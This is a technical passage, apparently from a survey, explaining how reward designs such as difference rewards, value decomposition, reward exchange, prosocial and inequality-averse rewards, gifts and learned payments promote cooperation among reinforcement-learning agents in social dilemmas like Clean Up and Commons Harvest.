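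There is also an exception for people who dislike risk. *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams* (Rasmusen, 1987) analyses a "massacre" contract, which punishes all members but one when output is low. The budget can still balance because the spared member collects what the others lose. In the example, the three members lose only 4 each on average when output falls, but if chance decides who is spared, a sufficiently cautious member may find the gamble worse than a certain loss of 5.

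Learning agents usually avoid the problem because their rewards are numbers that a designer can copy. If all three agents train on total output minus total costs, work by any one of them adds 7 to each agent's reward, and nobody has to pay for the extra copies. If they train on the average instead, work adds 7/3 to each reward, which is still positive because the agents share the cost as well as the output.

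A designer can bring the problem back by sharing the benefits of an action but not its penalties. For example, three delivery robots might each be rewarded for the fleet's average number of parcels delivered, minus a penalty for their own battery use. If an extra trip delivers 12 parcels and carries a battery penalty of 5, the robot that makes it gains 4 and loses 5, so it will learn to stay at the depot.

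The theorem applies in full when agents divide something that nobody can copy. For example, if three companies' agents share the income from a joint service, and each company trains its agent on its own profit, the agents are in the same position as Holmström's team.

### Difference rewards

One remedy for the noise is to reward each agent for the difference it makes. David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer developed this idea around 2000. They called one version the "wonderful life utility", after the film in which a man sees what his town would have been like without him. The difference reward for agent i is

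D_i = G(a) − G(a_−i, c_i).

Here G is the team's result and a is the list of all the agents' actions. The second term keeps the other agents' actions a_−i the same but replaces agent i's action with a default c_i, such as doing nothing.

Agent i's choice has no effect on the second term, so when the agent changes its action, D_i and G change by the same amount. It cannot raise its own reward without raising the team's. Anything the agent has no influence over appears in both terms and cancels. In the team of a hundred with independent contributions, an agent would again need about eight tries of each action instead of 800. A road charge equal to the delay a car causes others works on the same principle.

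Suppose two wolves can catch a prey worth 10 only by attacking together. When both attack, the team gets 10, and if either had not attacked, it would have got 0. Each wolf's difference reward is 10 − 0 = 10, so each is credited with the whole catch. The rewards add up to 20, twice what the prey is worth. This doesn't matter if the rewards are only used for training, but to pay them in money, someone outside the team would have to put in another 10.

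If either wolf could have made the catch alone, each one's difference reward is 10 − 10 = 0, so neither gets any credit for it. That is reasonable for guiding each wolf's choices, since either could have gone after something else, but it would be a poor way to divide the catch between them.

Difference rewards require an estimate of what would have happened without the agent. With a simulator, the designer can rerun the step once for each agent. This is harder over a long episode, because removing one cleaner from Clean Up could push pollution over the threshold and change the harvest from then on.

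They also do nothing for hunts that penalise lone attempts, because the attacking wolf's difference reward contains the full penalty.

### Learning who deserves credit

VDN learns to divide the credit from experience, without a simulator. Written out, its sum of the agents' scores is

Q_team = Q_1(o_1, a_1) + … + Q_n(o_n, a_n),

where o_i is what agent i observes and a_i is its action. After each step, the method compares the sum with the team reward that followed and adjusts all the terms to reduce the error. Each term depends only on its own agent's observation and action, so it can account only for the part of the reward that these help to predict. If one agent picks an apple out of its teammate's sight, its own term can learn to predict the reward, while the teammate's term can at most absorb the average.

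*Diversity Through Exclusion (DTE)* (2023) describes this as assigning credit by how well an agent's state and action predict the team's return, and builds a single-agent method on the same idea. But an agent can predict a reward it did nothing to cause, such as when it watches its teammate close in on a prey. This usually does little harm, because the prediction is much the same whatever the watching agent does, so it barely affects which action the agent chooses.

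Sunehag and colleagues tested the method in tasks for two agents. In one, the team gains 10 points when the first agent eats an apple and loses 10 when it eats a lemon. When the second agent eats them, the team gains or loses only 1. Lemons block the way to the apples. The second agent should therefore eat the lemons and leave the apples to its teammate, which is the opposite of what it would do for its own score. Over ten training runs per method, the additive networks did better than independent learners and better than a single joint learner.

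*Learning to Coordinate via Multiple Graph Neural Networks* (2021) explains that VDN, QMIX and QTRAN all assume that the actions that look best to each agent separately are also best for the team. VDN's sum always satisfies this assumption, but it can differ from the true values, as it did in the matrix game above.

VDN had mixed results in Guo and colleagues' experiments. It beat individual rewards in several environments, including all three versions of Commons Harvest. But in Clean Up, its agents cleaned about 14 patches of water, while agents trained on the plain common reward cleaned about 110. Guo and colleagues blame VDN's additive decomposition. However, the decomposition may not be the only cause, because VDN uses Q-learning and the common-reward agents used a policy-gradient method.

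Another approach, which the algorithm COMA uses, compares an agent's action with the other actions it might have taken. A neural network learns Q(s, a), the value of all the agents' actions together. The agent's credit for its action is

A_i = Q(s, a) − Σ_b π_i(b) Q(s, (a_−i, b)),

where π_i(b) is the probability that its policy chooses action b. The second term is called a counterfactual baseline. It is the average value over the agent's own options, with the other agents' actions held fixed. If a wolf attacks half the time and its partner is attacking, the baseline for a catch worth 10 is 5. Attacking then gets a credit of +5 and holding back gets −5.

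Subtracting the baseline removes noise. It does not change the average direction of learning, because the baseline does not depend on which action the agent took. The credit is still only as accurate as the learned values, which are hardest to learn for combinations of actions the agents seldom try.

### Rewarding progress without changing the goal

Team rewards can also arrive too late to help much. Wolves rewarded only for a capture may wander for a long time before they learn anything. One fix is a bonus for being near the prey, but if the bonus is large enough, the wolves get the most reward by staying beside the prey without catching it.

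Potential-based shaping avoids this. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. As before, γ is the discount factor. If Φ is minus the distance between the prey and the farther wolf, a step closer earns about 1 and a step back loses about 1. Apart from small effects of discounting, walking in a circle earns nothing.

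Over a whole episode, each potential enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so all but the first and last cancel. If the potential is zero at the end, the discounted bonuses add up to −Φ(s_0), where s_0 is the starting state. No policy can change this sum. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that this shaping preserves a single agent's best policies. The same cancellation holds for each agent in a group while the others' policies stay fixed, so the equilibria do not change either.

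This guarantee also limits a designer who wants cooperation, because potential-based shaping cannot make cooperation an equilibrium if it was not one already. In a Stag Hunt, shaping can influence which equilibrium the agents reach, but a badly chosen potential may lead them to the worse one.

### Training that breaks down

Including other agents' payoffs in an agent's reward can also make training unstable. In *Coopetition-Gym v1*, Pant and Yu (2026) trained 16 algorithms in 20 environments, several of them modelled on business alliances. They compared private rewards, rewards that added a weighted part of the partners' payoffs, and a fully shared reward. The paper is a preprint documenting a software platform, and they call the findings illustrative. Most results come from seven to ten training runs with different random seeds.

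Adding the partners' payoffs lowered the return in only 5 of 287 algorithm-environment pairings, all in environments about trust. This count may understate the harm, because if the return includes the partner-payoff terms, it can rise even when the agents behave no better. Pant and Yu are measuring how much of the return comes from those terms.

The failures were more severe in an environment based on the Apache web-server project. Three related algorithms, MADDPG, MATD3 and M3DDPG, had 13 runs each under each type of reward. When the reward included the partners' payoffs, all 39 runs broke down, with results that were no longer finite numbers. The same happened when the reward was fully shared. With private rewards, 35 of the 39 runs converged.

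Pant and Yu could not separate three possible causes: the combined reward's link to the partners' payoffs, its greater variance and its larger size. The distinction matters to a designer because a reward that is merely too large can be divided by a constant. Other algorithms trained without trouble in the same environment under all three rewards. In a negotiation environment, an algorithm called MASAC ended with negative returns in three of seven runs with private rewards, but did well once its reward included the partners' payoffs.

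### How team players do with strangers

The agents described so far played with the partners they trained with. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) used the first version of Melting Pot to test what happens when the partners change. The study trained three algorithms in 21 environments, for a billion steps each. Except in purely competitive games, it also trained a "prosocial" version of each algorithm, which learned from the group's average reward. It then placed the agents among unfamiliar players in about 85 test scenarios.

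Overall, the prosocial agents scored lower than the selfish ones. In an eight-player Stag Hunt, two of the prosocial algorithms had done about as well in training as their selfish counterparts, but with strangers they scored closer to random play. The prosocial agents had only met cooperators, so they had not learned to protect themselves against defectors. In Clean Up, however, only the prosocial agents learned policies that were clearly better than acting at random.

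Each algorithm had only one training run per environment, so a result from a single environment may be due to chance. The scoring also worked against the prosocial agents because it counted only the rewards of the agents under test. An agent that gave up 1 unit of reward to earn a stranger 3 scored 1 lower.

Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues measured the strangers' rewards separately and found that strangers earned more on average alongside prosocial agents. The main exceptions were cooking and chemistry tasks that the prosocial agents had never learned to do well. In Chicken, the strangers earned far more, but their rewards became slightly less equal, probably because not every stranger could find a prosocial agent to exploit.

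## Weighing an agent's own reward against the others'

A team reward makes each agent weigh the others' rewards as much as its own, which is often more than cooperation requires. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, an agent cooperates once its partner's reward counts a little over a third as much as its own. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, measure how hard a dilemma is by how much of its own reward each agent can keep while cooperation remains its best choice.

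### The self-interest level

Suppose each of n agents keeps a share s of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the others. Agent i then receives

r′_i = s r_i + (1 − s)/(n − 1) × (the sum of the other agents' rewards).

Willis and colleagues call this reward exchange. It moves reward between agents without creating any. At s = 1 each agent keeps all of its own reward, and at s = 1/n every agent receives the group average, which is the team reward. The self-interest level, s*, is the largest s at which cooperation is dominant, meaning it is the best choice whatever the others do.

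In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that cooperates lowers its own reward by 1 and raises its partner's by 3. If each agent keeps a fraction s of its reward and gives the rest to the other, an agent gains by cooperating when 3(1 − s) > s, or s < 3/4. When both keep 0.7, an agent facing a cooperator gets 3 for cooperating and 2.8 for defecting, and an agent facing a defector gets 1.2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. At exactly 3/4, the agent is indifferent.

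In the Stag Hunt, an agent with a cooperative partner already does best by cooperating, so the weight s on its own reward matters only when the partner defects. Cooperating then lowers the agent's reward from 1 to 0 and raises its partner's from 1 to 3. With weight 1 − s on the partner's reward, the agent does better by cooperating if 2(1 − s) > s, or s < 2/3. Chicken has the same threshold because cooperating with a cooperator, rather than defecting, lowers the agent's reward by 1 and raises its partner's by 2.

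By this measure the Stag Hunt is harder than the Prisoner's Dilemma, which seems backwards because mutual cooperation in the Stag Hunt is an equilibrium even without any exchange of reward. But the measure requires cooperation to be dominant, which is a stricter condition. Each agent gives up a third of its reward only to remove the equilibrium in which both defect. A designer who can start both agents off cooperating doesn't need the exchange.

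The level falls as the group grows. If cooperating costs an agent d and brings the others c in total, then

s* = c / (c + (n − 1)d).

With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3, agents can keep 3/4 in a group of two, 3/5 in a group of three, 1/4 in a group of ten and about 0.03 in a group of a hundred. In every case, an agent can weigh its own reward up to three times as heavily as each other agent's. Its own share shrinks because there are more of the others, not because it has to be more altruistic toward each of them.

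### Sharing with the agents that matter

Equal exchange is wasteful when agents affect some of the others more than the rest. Willis and colleagues illustrate this with three players in a ring. A player that cooperates gives up 1 and brings 3 to the next player and nothing to the third. Under equal exchange, each player keeps a share s of its own reward and splits the rest equally between the other two. The beneficiary therefore sends half of what it gives away to the third player, whose choices have no effect on it. The cooperator loses s and gets back 3(1 − s)/2, so it gains by cooperating only if s is below 3/5.

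The players can do better if each chooses where its reward goes. A transfer matrix lists these choices, with one row for each giver:

| | To player 1 | To player 2 | To player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 gives | 3/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Player 2 gives | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0 |
| Player 3 gives | 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 |

Each player now sends a quarter of its reward to the one player whose cooperation benefits it. Cooperating lowers a player's own reward by 1, of which it bears 3/4, and raises another player's reward by 3, of which it gets back 1/4. It therefore breaks even, and a slightly larger transfer makes cooperation dominant. Willis and colleagues score a transfer matrix by the smallest share of its own reward that any player keeps. They define the general self-interest level as the highest score possible among matrices under which cooperation at least breaks even. In the ring, this level is 3/4 for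 any number of players. The matrix brings no improvement if the benefit of 3 is split evenly between the two other players, because both then have to reward the cooperator.

Many real groups probably lie between these cases. In a circle where a player's influence halves with each step of distance, the general level falls towards 3/7 as the circle grows. At that limit, each player has to share only with its two immediate neighbours.

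The best matrix is the solution to a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem. Each additional player more than doubles the number of conditions. Solving the program on a laptop took 86 seconds for 17 players, and the time roughly tripled with each player added.

Universal cooperation isn't always the best outcome. In one of the games that Willis and colleagues construct, total reward is highest when exactly two of the three players cooperate. Equal exchange treats all three alike, so it can't determine which one should defect. A transfer matrix can, but the players must first agree on which player will defect, and each then keeps only 3/11 of its own reward. Clean Up raises a similar problem, since only some of the players need to clean the river.

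### Estimating the level by training

Nobody can write out the payoffs of every possible policy in Commons Harvest or Clean Up, so *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) estimates the self-interest level by training agents under different values of s.

Willis and colleagues used a curriculum with two stages. In the first, one agent learned the environment alone, then others joined one at a time, each keeping all of its own reward. In the second, the full group continued training while s fell step by step from 1 to 1/n. They ran the procedure with five random seeds, and each step lasted 18 million moves in the environment. They deliberately made the test hard by starting the exchange with selfish agents. If even these agents learn to cooperate at some value of s, agents that start differently probably will too.

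In the first stage on Commons Harvest, a single agent collected the most apples, and groups of two to four still did well in all five runs. Groups of five to seven stripped the patches early, and nothing could grow back. Willis and colleagues explain that an agent gets the whole benefit of an apple it picks, while all the agents share the loss from slower regrowth. With more agents, each bears less of that loss.

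Exchange then restored the harvest. The table gives the total reward of the seven agents near the threshold, with the standard deviation across runs in brackets. The second column, calculated from s, shows how heavily an agent weighs its own reward relative to any one other agent's.

| Share kept, s | Own weight : each other's | Commons Harvest | Clean Up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 5 : 1 | 208 (231) | |
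| 0.33 | 3 : 1 | 295 (171) | 3,646 (416) |
| 0.29 | 5 : 2 | 540 (45) | 4,173 (374) |
| 0.25 | 2 : 1 | 510 (48) | 4,613 (439) |
| 0.22 | 5 : 3 | 524 (30) | 4,289 (674) |
| 0.18 | 4 : 3 | | 4,313 (504) |

Willis and colleagues take the largest s whose total is not statistically worse than the best one. This puts the level between 0.29 and 0.33 for Commons Harvest and between 0.25 and 0.29 for Clean Up. The difference between the two environments depends on the significance threshold. At s = 0.29, the Clean Up result had a p-value of 0.06, so it counted as worse than the best under the threshold of 0.1 that they used. Under the more usual threshold of 0.05, both environments would have the same level.

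A rough calculation suggests that the Commons Harvest estimate is also cautious. Suppose each apple picked too early reduces the group's later harvest by k apples, with the loss spread evenly over n agents. A selfish agent gains 1 and loses k/n, so it holds back only if k is greater than n. If the collapse happens as the group grows from four to five agents, k is between 4 and 5. With reward exchange, the agent's net gain from picking becomes s − k/n, so seven agents should hold back at any s below about 0.57. The measured level is little more than half that. Crowding may change k, but part of the gap could come from the test, which requires agents to recover from a collapse they have already learned.

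A second experiment gives this some support. Willis and colleagues took policies that had only trained alone and put them directly into the full group. The policies failed to cooperate with no exchange, but succeeded at the estimated level and, more slowly, at a slightly larger s. In both environments, the best results came at the estimated level, not with a team reward. Willis and colleagues suspect that the larger personal stake makes credit assignment easier, which fits the earlier finding that partial sharing beat a common reward in Clean Up.

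Even with exchange, the seven agents in Commons Harvest collected less than one agent working alone. Under a team reward, all seven would have been better off if one had followed the solitary agent's policy and the other six had stayed out of its way.

In recordings of Clean Up before the exchange, three agents cleaned the river at the start, left as soon as apples appeared and came back only when the apples had stopped growing. After the exchange, one of them cleaned full-time, picked no apples and received only its share of what the others collected.

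### A dilemma that turned out not to be one

The third environment, Externality Mushrooms, has five agents and four kinds of mushroom. A red mushroom gives a reward of 1 to the agent that eats it. A green one gives 2, divided among all five agents, and a blue one gives 3, divided among the other four. Orange mushrooms destroy red ones. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow.

Reward exchange slightly lowered the total reward here, even though private and common interest seem to conflict. When Willis and colleagues varied the mix of cooperative and defecting policies, the group did best with one defector. The environment therefore does not meet their definition of a social dilemma, and they give it no self-interest level.

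Their explanation is that eating green mushrooms benefits even a selfish agent. The agent gets a reward of only 0.4 from a green mushroom, compared with 1 from a red one, but more green mushrooms then grow, and it gets a share of the reward whenever another agent eats one. Agents trained with the curriculum learned this, while those trained without it ate almost nothing but red mushrooms and ended up with low rewards. Poor results from selfish learners are therefore weak evidence of a social dilemma, since the agents may have failed to learn what was in their own interest.

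### Committing in advance

Reward exchange assumes that the agents commit to a fixed share before they start, that they cannot withdraw later, and that a unit of reward is worth the same to all of them. A designer who trains every agent can meet these conditions by changing the reward in the code. Agents with different owners need an enforceable agreement, and Willis and colleagues suggest legal contracts, contracts that execute automatically on a blockchain, or programs that can inspect one another before they interact. A single agreement to share rewards is simpler to write than payments for particular actions, which need an amount set for every situation.

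Agents will not always want to commit to a reward exchange. In Chicken, an agent that expects its partner to give way can defect and get 4, whereas after the exchange both cooperate and it gets 3. Willis and colleagues acknowledge that the commitment is not rational for an agent with this belief. The agents that most need restraining may therefore have the least reason to agree.

### Making one agent prosocial

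A designer who controls only one agent can still change that agent's reward. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, give it the reward

U_i = (1 − α) r_i + α r_j,

where r_j is the partner's reward. This has the same form as reward exchange between two agents, with s = 1 − α, but nothing is transferred and the partner's reward stays as it was.

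In the Stag Hunt above, a selfish agent cooperates if it thinks its partner will cooperate with probability above 1/2. For a prosocial agent, the threshold falls to (1 − 3α)/2, so once α exceeds 1/3, the agent cooperates whatever it expects its partner to do. Its selfish partner sees it cooperate round after round and learns that cooperating earns more reward. Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that in any two-player Stag Hunt, making either agent sufficiently prosocial makes mutual cooperation the only outcome learning converges to. The prosocial agent ends up with more reward for itself, even though its designer trained it on a different objective.

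In simulations of a matrix game with α at 0.5, making one agent prosocial helped almost as much as making both prosocial. Results in grid games were mixed. In one game, a young plant gave a reward of 1 to whoever picked it, while a mature plant gave 2 to both agents. When a single prosocial agent waited for plants to mature, the other easily learned to wait too. In another game, a dangerous stag chased the nearest agent, and both agents had to step on it together to earn a reward. One prosocial agent made little difference in this game, because the agent being chased usually ran into the stag alone during early exploration and learned to keep away, even if it was the prosocial one. When both were prosocial, the agent not being chased had a reason to come and help.

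Larger groups were harder to influence. With five agents on a star-shaped network, making the central agent prosocial greatly raised the chance that all of them cooperated, but one prosocial agent had little effect when every agent was linked to every other. Peysakhovich and Lerer also tried a game in which the least hard-working of five agents determines a project's success, and making all five prosocial still gave poor results. This makes sense because an agent that works harder than the slowest one lowers its own reward without helping anybody, so no weight on the others' rewards makes the extra effort worthwhile.

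The method depends on a partner that adapts and a game that is a Stag Hunt. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent with α at 0.5 always cooperates, and a selfish partner learns to defect, which earns the partner 4 and the agent 0. Peysakhovich and Lerer warn of this exploitation and recommend agents that cooperate only conditionally in such games. They also note that prosocial rewards can add the same noise that slows learning with a team reward.

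### Penalties for inequality

Hughes and colleagues add penalties for unequal rewards, using a model that economists developed to explain human behaviour in laboratory games. An agent's reward becomes

U_i = r_i − α/(N − 1) × Σ max(r_j − r_i, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ max(r_i − r_j, 0),

where the sums run over the N − 1 other agents. Here α penalises the agent for earning less than the others, and β penalises it for earning more.

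In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a β above 1/4 makes cooperation the better reply to a cooperator, because defecting then earns less than 4 − 4 × 1/4 = 3, the payoff for mutual cooperation. But an agent that cooperates with a defector still gets 0, minus a penalty for being behind, so mutual defection remains an equilibrium. The penalties turn the game into a kind of Stag Hunt. Reward exchange below the self-interest level removes the mutual-defection equilibrium.

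In longer games, agents collect rewards at different times, so Hughes and colleagues compare running totals in which older rewards count less and less. They tested groups of five in Clean Up and in Harvest, their version of Commons Harvest. Agents could fine one another, losing 1 reward for each fine they imposed and 50 for each fine they received.

The two penalties worked in different environments. In Clean Up, agents with a penalty for being ahead reached a high total reward, with two of the five regularly cleaning the river. The penalty for being behind did not help there. In Harvest it was the more effective of the two, and a single agent trained with it was enough to make the harvest sustainable, because that agent fined others as soon as they took too much. Hughes and colleagues argue that the timing of the penalty matters because it gives an agent a signal long before the apples run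 out. When they delayed the penalties, the benefit disappeared.

Both solutions have serious drawbacks. In Harvest, the agents lost a large part of the rewards to fines. In Clean Up, most or all of the group needed the penalty for being ahead, because selfish agents can easily exploit those trained with it. The coefficients α = 5 and β = 0.05 gave the best results in a search over many values, but a designer cannot derive them from the model for a new environment.

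### Social value orientation and mixed populations

In psychology, social value orientation describes how a person prefers to divide resources between themselves and others. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, represent it as an angle. If an agent earns r_i and the others earn r̄ on average, the current reward angle is

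θ = arctan(r̄ / r_i).

The angle is 0° if the agent gets everything, 45° if it earns the same as the others on average, and 90° if it gets nothing. Each agent has a target angle θ* and learns from

U_i = r_i − w |θ* − θ|,

where w sets the strength of the preference. The angle depends only on proportions. An agent with a target of 45° pays no penalty if everybody earns 10, and none if everybody earns 1, so only its own reward gives it a reason to prefer the first.

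McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents and drew five at random for each episode. The agents in some populations all had the same target, while in others the targets varied around an average. The environments were Clean Up and HarvestPatch, a version of Commons Harvest with separate patches of apples. Equality runs from 0, when one agent gets everything, to 1, when all get the same.

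| Targets in the population | HarvestPatch: total | Equality | Clean Up: total | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

Uniform altruists earned high totals but divided them very unequally. Every agent's target was to leave the rewards to others, but some agents still had to collect them. Most worked for the group while a few specialised in collecting apples, against their own targets. The total doesn't show this inequality, so McKee and colleagues also compared the median agent's reward, which was higher in mixed populations than in uniform ones, at 27.8 against 15.8 in HarvestPatch and 14.4 against 4.2 in Clean Up.

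This is weaker evidence for diversity than it appears, because the best populations had an average target of 75° and there was no uniform population at 75° to compare them with. Their success may be due as much to the average as to the mixture. Among the mixed populations, a wider spread of targets helped slightly in HarvestPatch when the average was high, but had no clear effect of this kind in Clean Up.

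The targets changed how agents behaved. In one mixed population for each environment, agents with higher targets cleaned more of the river, went to clean while apples were still in view, and were more likely to spare the last apple in a patch. Overall, though, agents acted somewhat more selfishly than their targets. McKee and colleagues had to tune w separately for each environment, and they leave open how to find the best mixture of targets.

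Training in a varied population might also prepare agents for partners they haven't met. *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023) describes training against partners with diverse policies as promising, but treats the link between diverse preferences and success with new partners as an open problem.

### Learning the weights

The algorithm in *D3C* (2020) learns how agents should mix their rewards, so the designer does not have to choose the weights. Each agent trains on a weighted mixture of all the agents' losses, which are rewards with the sign reversed. As they learn to act, the agents also adjust the weights to reduce an estimate of the price of anarchy, calculated for small changes from their current behaviour. Each agent can compute its own part of the estimate. Under the resulting rule, an agent keeps its weights while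 its loss is falling and changes them otherwise.

A second term in the rule limits how far the weights move, and the designer still has to set its strength. Willis and colleagues (2023) criticise this compromise between the group's loss and the size of the transfers because it can make D3C stop short of the best joint outcome. They point out that D3C did not match the best cooperative policies in its own experiments. A low price of anarchy doesn't guarantee coordination either. If two agents only need to choose the same action, every pure equilibrium is equally good, but the agents can still choose different actions.

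Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano (2026), in *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas*, learn the reward function from ranked examples of behaviour. They recorded 500 episodes in which two agents moved at random around a small orchard and some apples disappeared halfway through. They scored how well the group withstood the loss, using the apples eaten, the apples left, the inequality between the agents and the time each went without food. A bad result on any one of these measures pulls down the whole score.

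They then fitted a reward function that gives a higher total to the better episode in each pair. The best version combined this shared reward with each agent's own reward for eating. Some agents trained on the shared reward alone preserved the apples but ate very few.

In 500 test episodes with new disruptions, agents trained on the combined reward ate the last apple in 13.2% of episodes. They also ate more in total than agents trained with ordinary individual rewards or with QMIX, although their resilience score was not significantly better than QMIX's. In a larger orchard with four agents, those trained on the combined reward ate the last apple in 6 of 50 episodes, compared with 25 of 50 for those trained with individual rewards. Their episodes also lasted longer and they ate more, but the gain in resilience was again not statistically significant.

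This approach still requires hand-tuning, though in a different place. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues chose the four indicators, compared 27 configurations, and got their best results from six hand-designed features of the orchard. A reward based on the raw state did worse, perhaps because 500 episodes were too few. The method also assumes that agents can see the whole environment and that the designer knows when each disruption begins. In the tests, all the agents had trained on the same kind of reward. The nearest thing to an uncooperative partner was an agent that moved at random for 150 steps, which is a much milder threat than one that has learned to exploit the others' restraint.

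## Payments, punishments and contracts between agents

Under reward exchange, an agent gives others a fixed share of its reward regardless of what they do. Agents can also attach rewards and penalties to particular behaviour, for example by paying whoever cleans the river. The payment only has to exceed what the cleaner gives up, but someone has to fund it and check that the cleaning was done.

A peer incentive is a reward or penalty that one agent gives another. Much of the research on peer incentives uses this version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the row agent's payoff first:

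| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| Defect | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

Cooperating lowers an agent's own reward by 1 and raises its partner's by 2. An incentive of more than 1 therefore makes cooperation the better choice, and the partner could give up anything less than 2 to provide it and still gain.

### Gifts

The simplest peer incentive is a gift. Lupu and Precup (2020), in *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gave ten agents in Commons Harvest an extra action that hands out a reward of 1, split equally among the agents in front of the giver. They compared three rules for where the reward comes from. Under the zero-sum rule, the giver loses 1 with each gift. Under the fixed-budget rule, each agent starts an episode with 40 units that it can only give away. Under the replenishable rule, an agent earns one unit to give away for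 every two apples it collects. Gifts from a budget don't reduce the giver's own reward, so they increase the total reward in the game.

Agents with either kind of budget overharvested between about episodes 1,500 and 3,500 of training, as did agents that could not give. Agents with zero-sum gifts avoided most of this collapse and reached their best returns nearly 2,000 episodes earlier.

Generosity explains little of the difference. Early in training, agents often act at random, and an agent that gives a gift at random loses 1 unit of reward if another agent is in front of it. Lupu and Precup believe that the agents learned to avoid this loss by firing the tagging beam, which has the same range as a gift and briefly removes the agents it hits. By the time apples became scarce, the agents already aimed well and could quickly remove competitors.

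Gifts may also have encouraged some restraint. When Lupu and Precup switched off both tagging and giving, the agents trained with zero-sum gifts became greedy more slowly than the others, though all of them eventually did.

Under all three rules, the agents eventually almost stopped giving. They could not tell one another apart, so they could not favour those that showed restraint or cut off those that never gave. Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) point out in *Get It in Writing* that gifting cannot change the equilibria of a game. In a single round, for example, an agent that has promised a gift does better by keeping the gift for itself, so its partner has no reason to rely on the promise.

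Gifts can still help agents reach cooperation when it is already an equilibrium. In *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021) use zero-sum gifts this way in coordination games.

### Paying a partner that learns

Ordinary reinforcement learning is also poorly suited to discovering that a payment works. The giver bears the cost now, but the recipient changes its behaviour only after it has learned from the payment, often many episodes later. Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, therefore train an agent's payments separately from its actions. In their method, LIO, each agent has a second neural network that takes in what the agent observes and what the others have just done, and outputs a reward for each of them. Training repeats four steps:

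1. The agents play an episode and collect their ordinary rewards plus any payments from others.
2. Each recipient updates its policy.
3. The agents play another episode with the updated policies.
4. Each giver calculates how a slightly different payment in the first episode would have changed its own reward in the second, and adjusts its payments.

The last step uses the chain rule. Let η be the giver's payment, θ the recipient's policy after its update, and J the giver's ordinary reward in the second episode. Then

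dJ/dη = (dθ/dη) × (dJ/dθ).

The giver multiplies the effect of the payment on what the recipient learns by the effect of the recipient's new policy on the giver. If there are several recipients, the giver adds up these products.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, let y be the probability that the recipient cooperates, and suppose the giver pays η each time the recipient cooperates. Cooperating then changes the recipient's reward by η − 1, so one update with learning rate β changes y by β(η − 1). Raising η by 1 adds β to that change, and since the recipient's cooperation is worth 2 to the giver, this brings the giver 2β, or 0.2 if β is 0.1.

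LIO subtracts α times the payments from the objective when it trains the payment network. Raising the payment by 1 therefore lowers the objective by αy, where y is the recipient's probability of cooperating. If α is 1 and the recipient cooperates half the time, the reduction is 0.5. The giver would cut its payments because the calculation includes only the effect of the next update, even though lasting cooperation is worth 2 per round and requires payments of only a little over 1. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that subtracting the payments could drive them to zero before they have had a measurable effect.

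Experimenters can avoid this by setting α close to zero, but then few agents pay. The payments are not deducted from the reward that the giver's policy learns from, so they are mostly new reward. Companies paying one another real money could not create new reward this way.

LIO did well in Escape Room, a game in which one agent earns 10 points by leaving through a door, but another agent has to lose 1 point by pulling a lever to open it. Pairs of LIO agents came close to the best possible total of 9. Ordinary learners had negative totals, and learners that could give rewards as an ordinary action succeeded in only some runs. In a two-agent version of Clean Up, one LIO agent specialised in cleaning while the other picked nearly all the apples and rewarded the cleaner.

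Two LIO agents also learn to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and Yang and colleagues prove that this happens for an idealised version of the method. But when they paired a LIO agent with an ordinary learner, the ordinary learner cooperated and the LIO agent defected. A payment just above 1 is enough to sustain this outcome. The ordinary learner then gets barely more than −2, the payoff from mutual defection, while the LIO agent gets 0 before subtracting its payments.

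The method gives recipients no way to refuse a payment. The giver also has to know or estimate what the others observe, what they do, what rewards they get and how they learn. A version in which each agent estimated the others' policies from their behaviour still solved Escape Room, but learned more slowly.

### A fixed token and the scale of rewards

In mutual acknowledgment token exchange (MATE), which Thomy Phan and colleagues introduced in 2022, agents exchange tokens of a fixed size x rather than learned payments. The exchange has two phases. First, an agent satisfied with its situation sends x to its neighbours. Each neighbour then adds the token to its own reward and responds with a positive or negative token, as *MEDIATE* (2024) describes.

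Two cooperators each receive a token and a positive response, so each gains 2x. A defector gives x to the partner it exploits and gets −x in response. Two defectors exchange nothing. With the usual letters for the payoffs, an agent now gets:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | R + 2x | S + x |
| Defect | T − x | P |

Against a cooperator, cooperating is at least as good as defecting if R + 2x ≥ T − x, which means x ≥ (T − R)/3. Against a defector, the condition is S + x ≥ P, which means x ≥ P − S. To meet both conditions, the token x must be at least the larger of P − S and (T − R)/3. In the matrix above, P − S is 1 and (T − R)/3 is 1/3, so the smallest token that works is 1, which leaves an agent facing a defector indifferent between cooperating and defecting.

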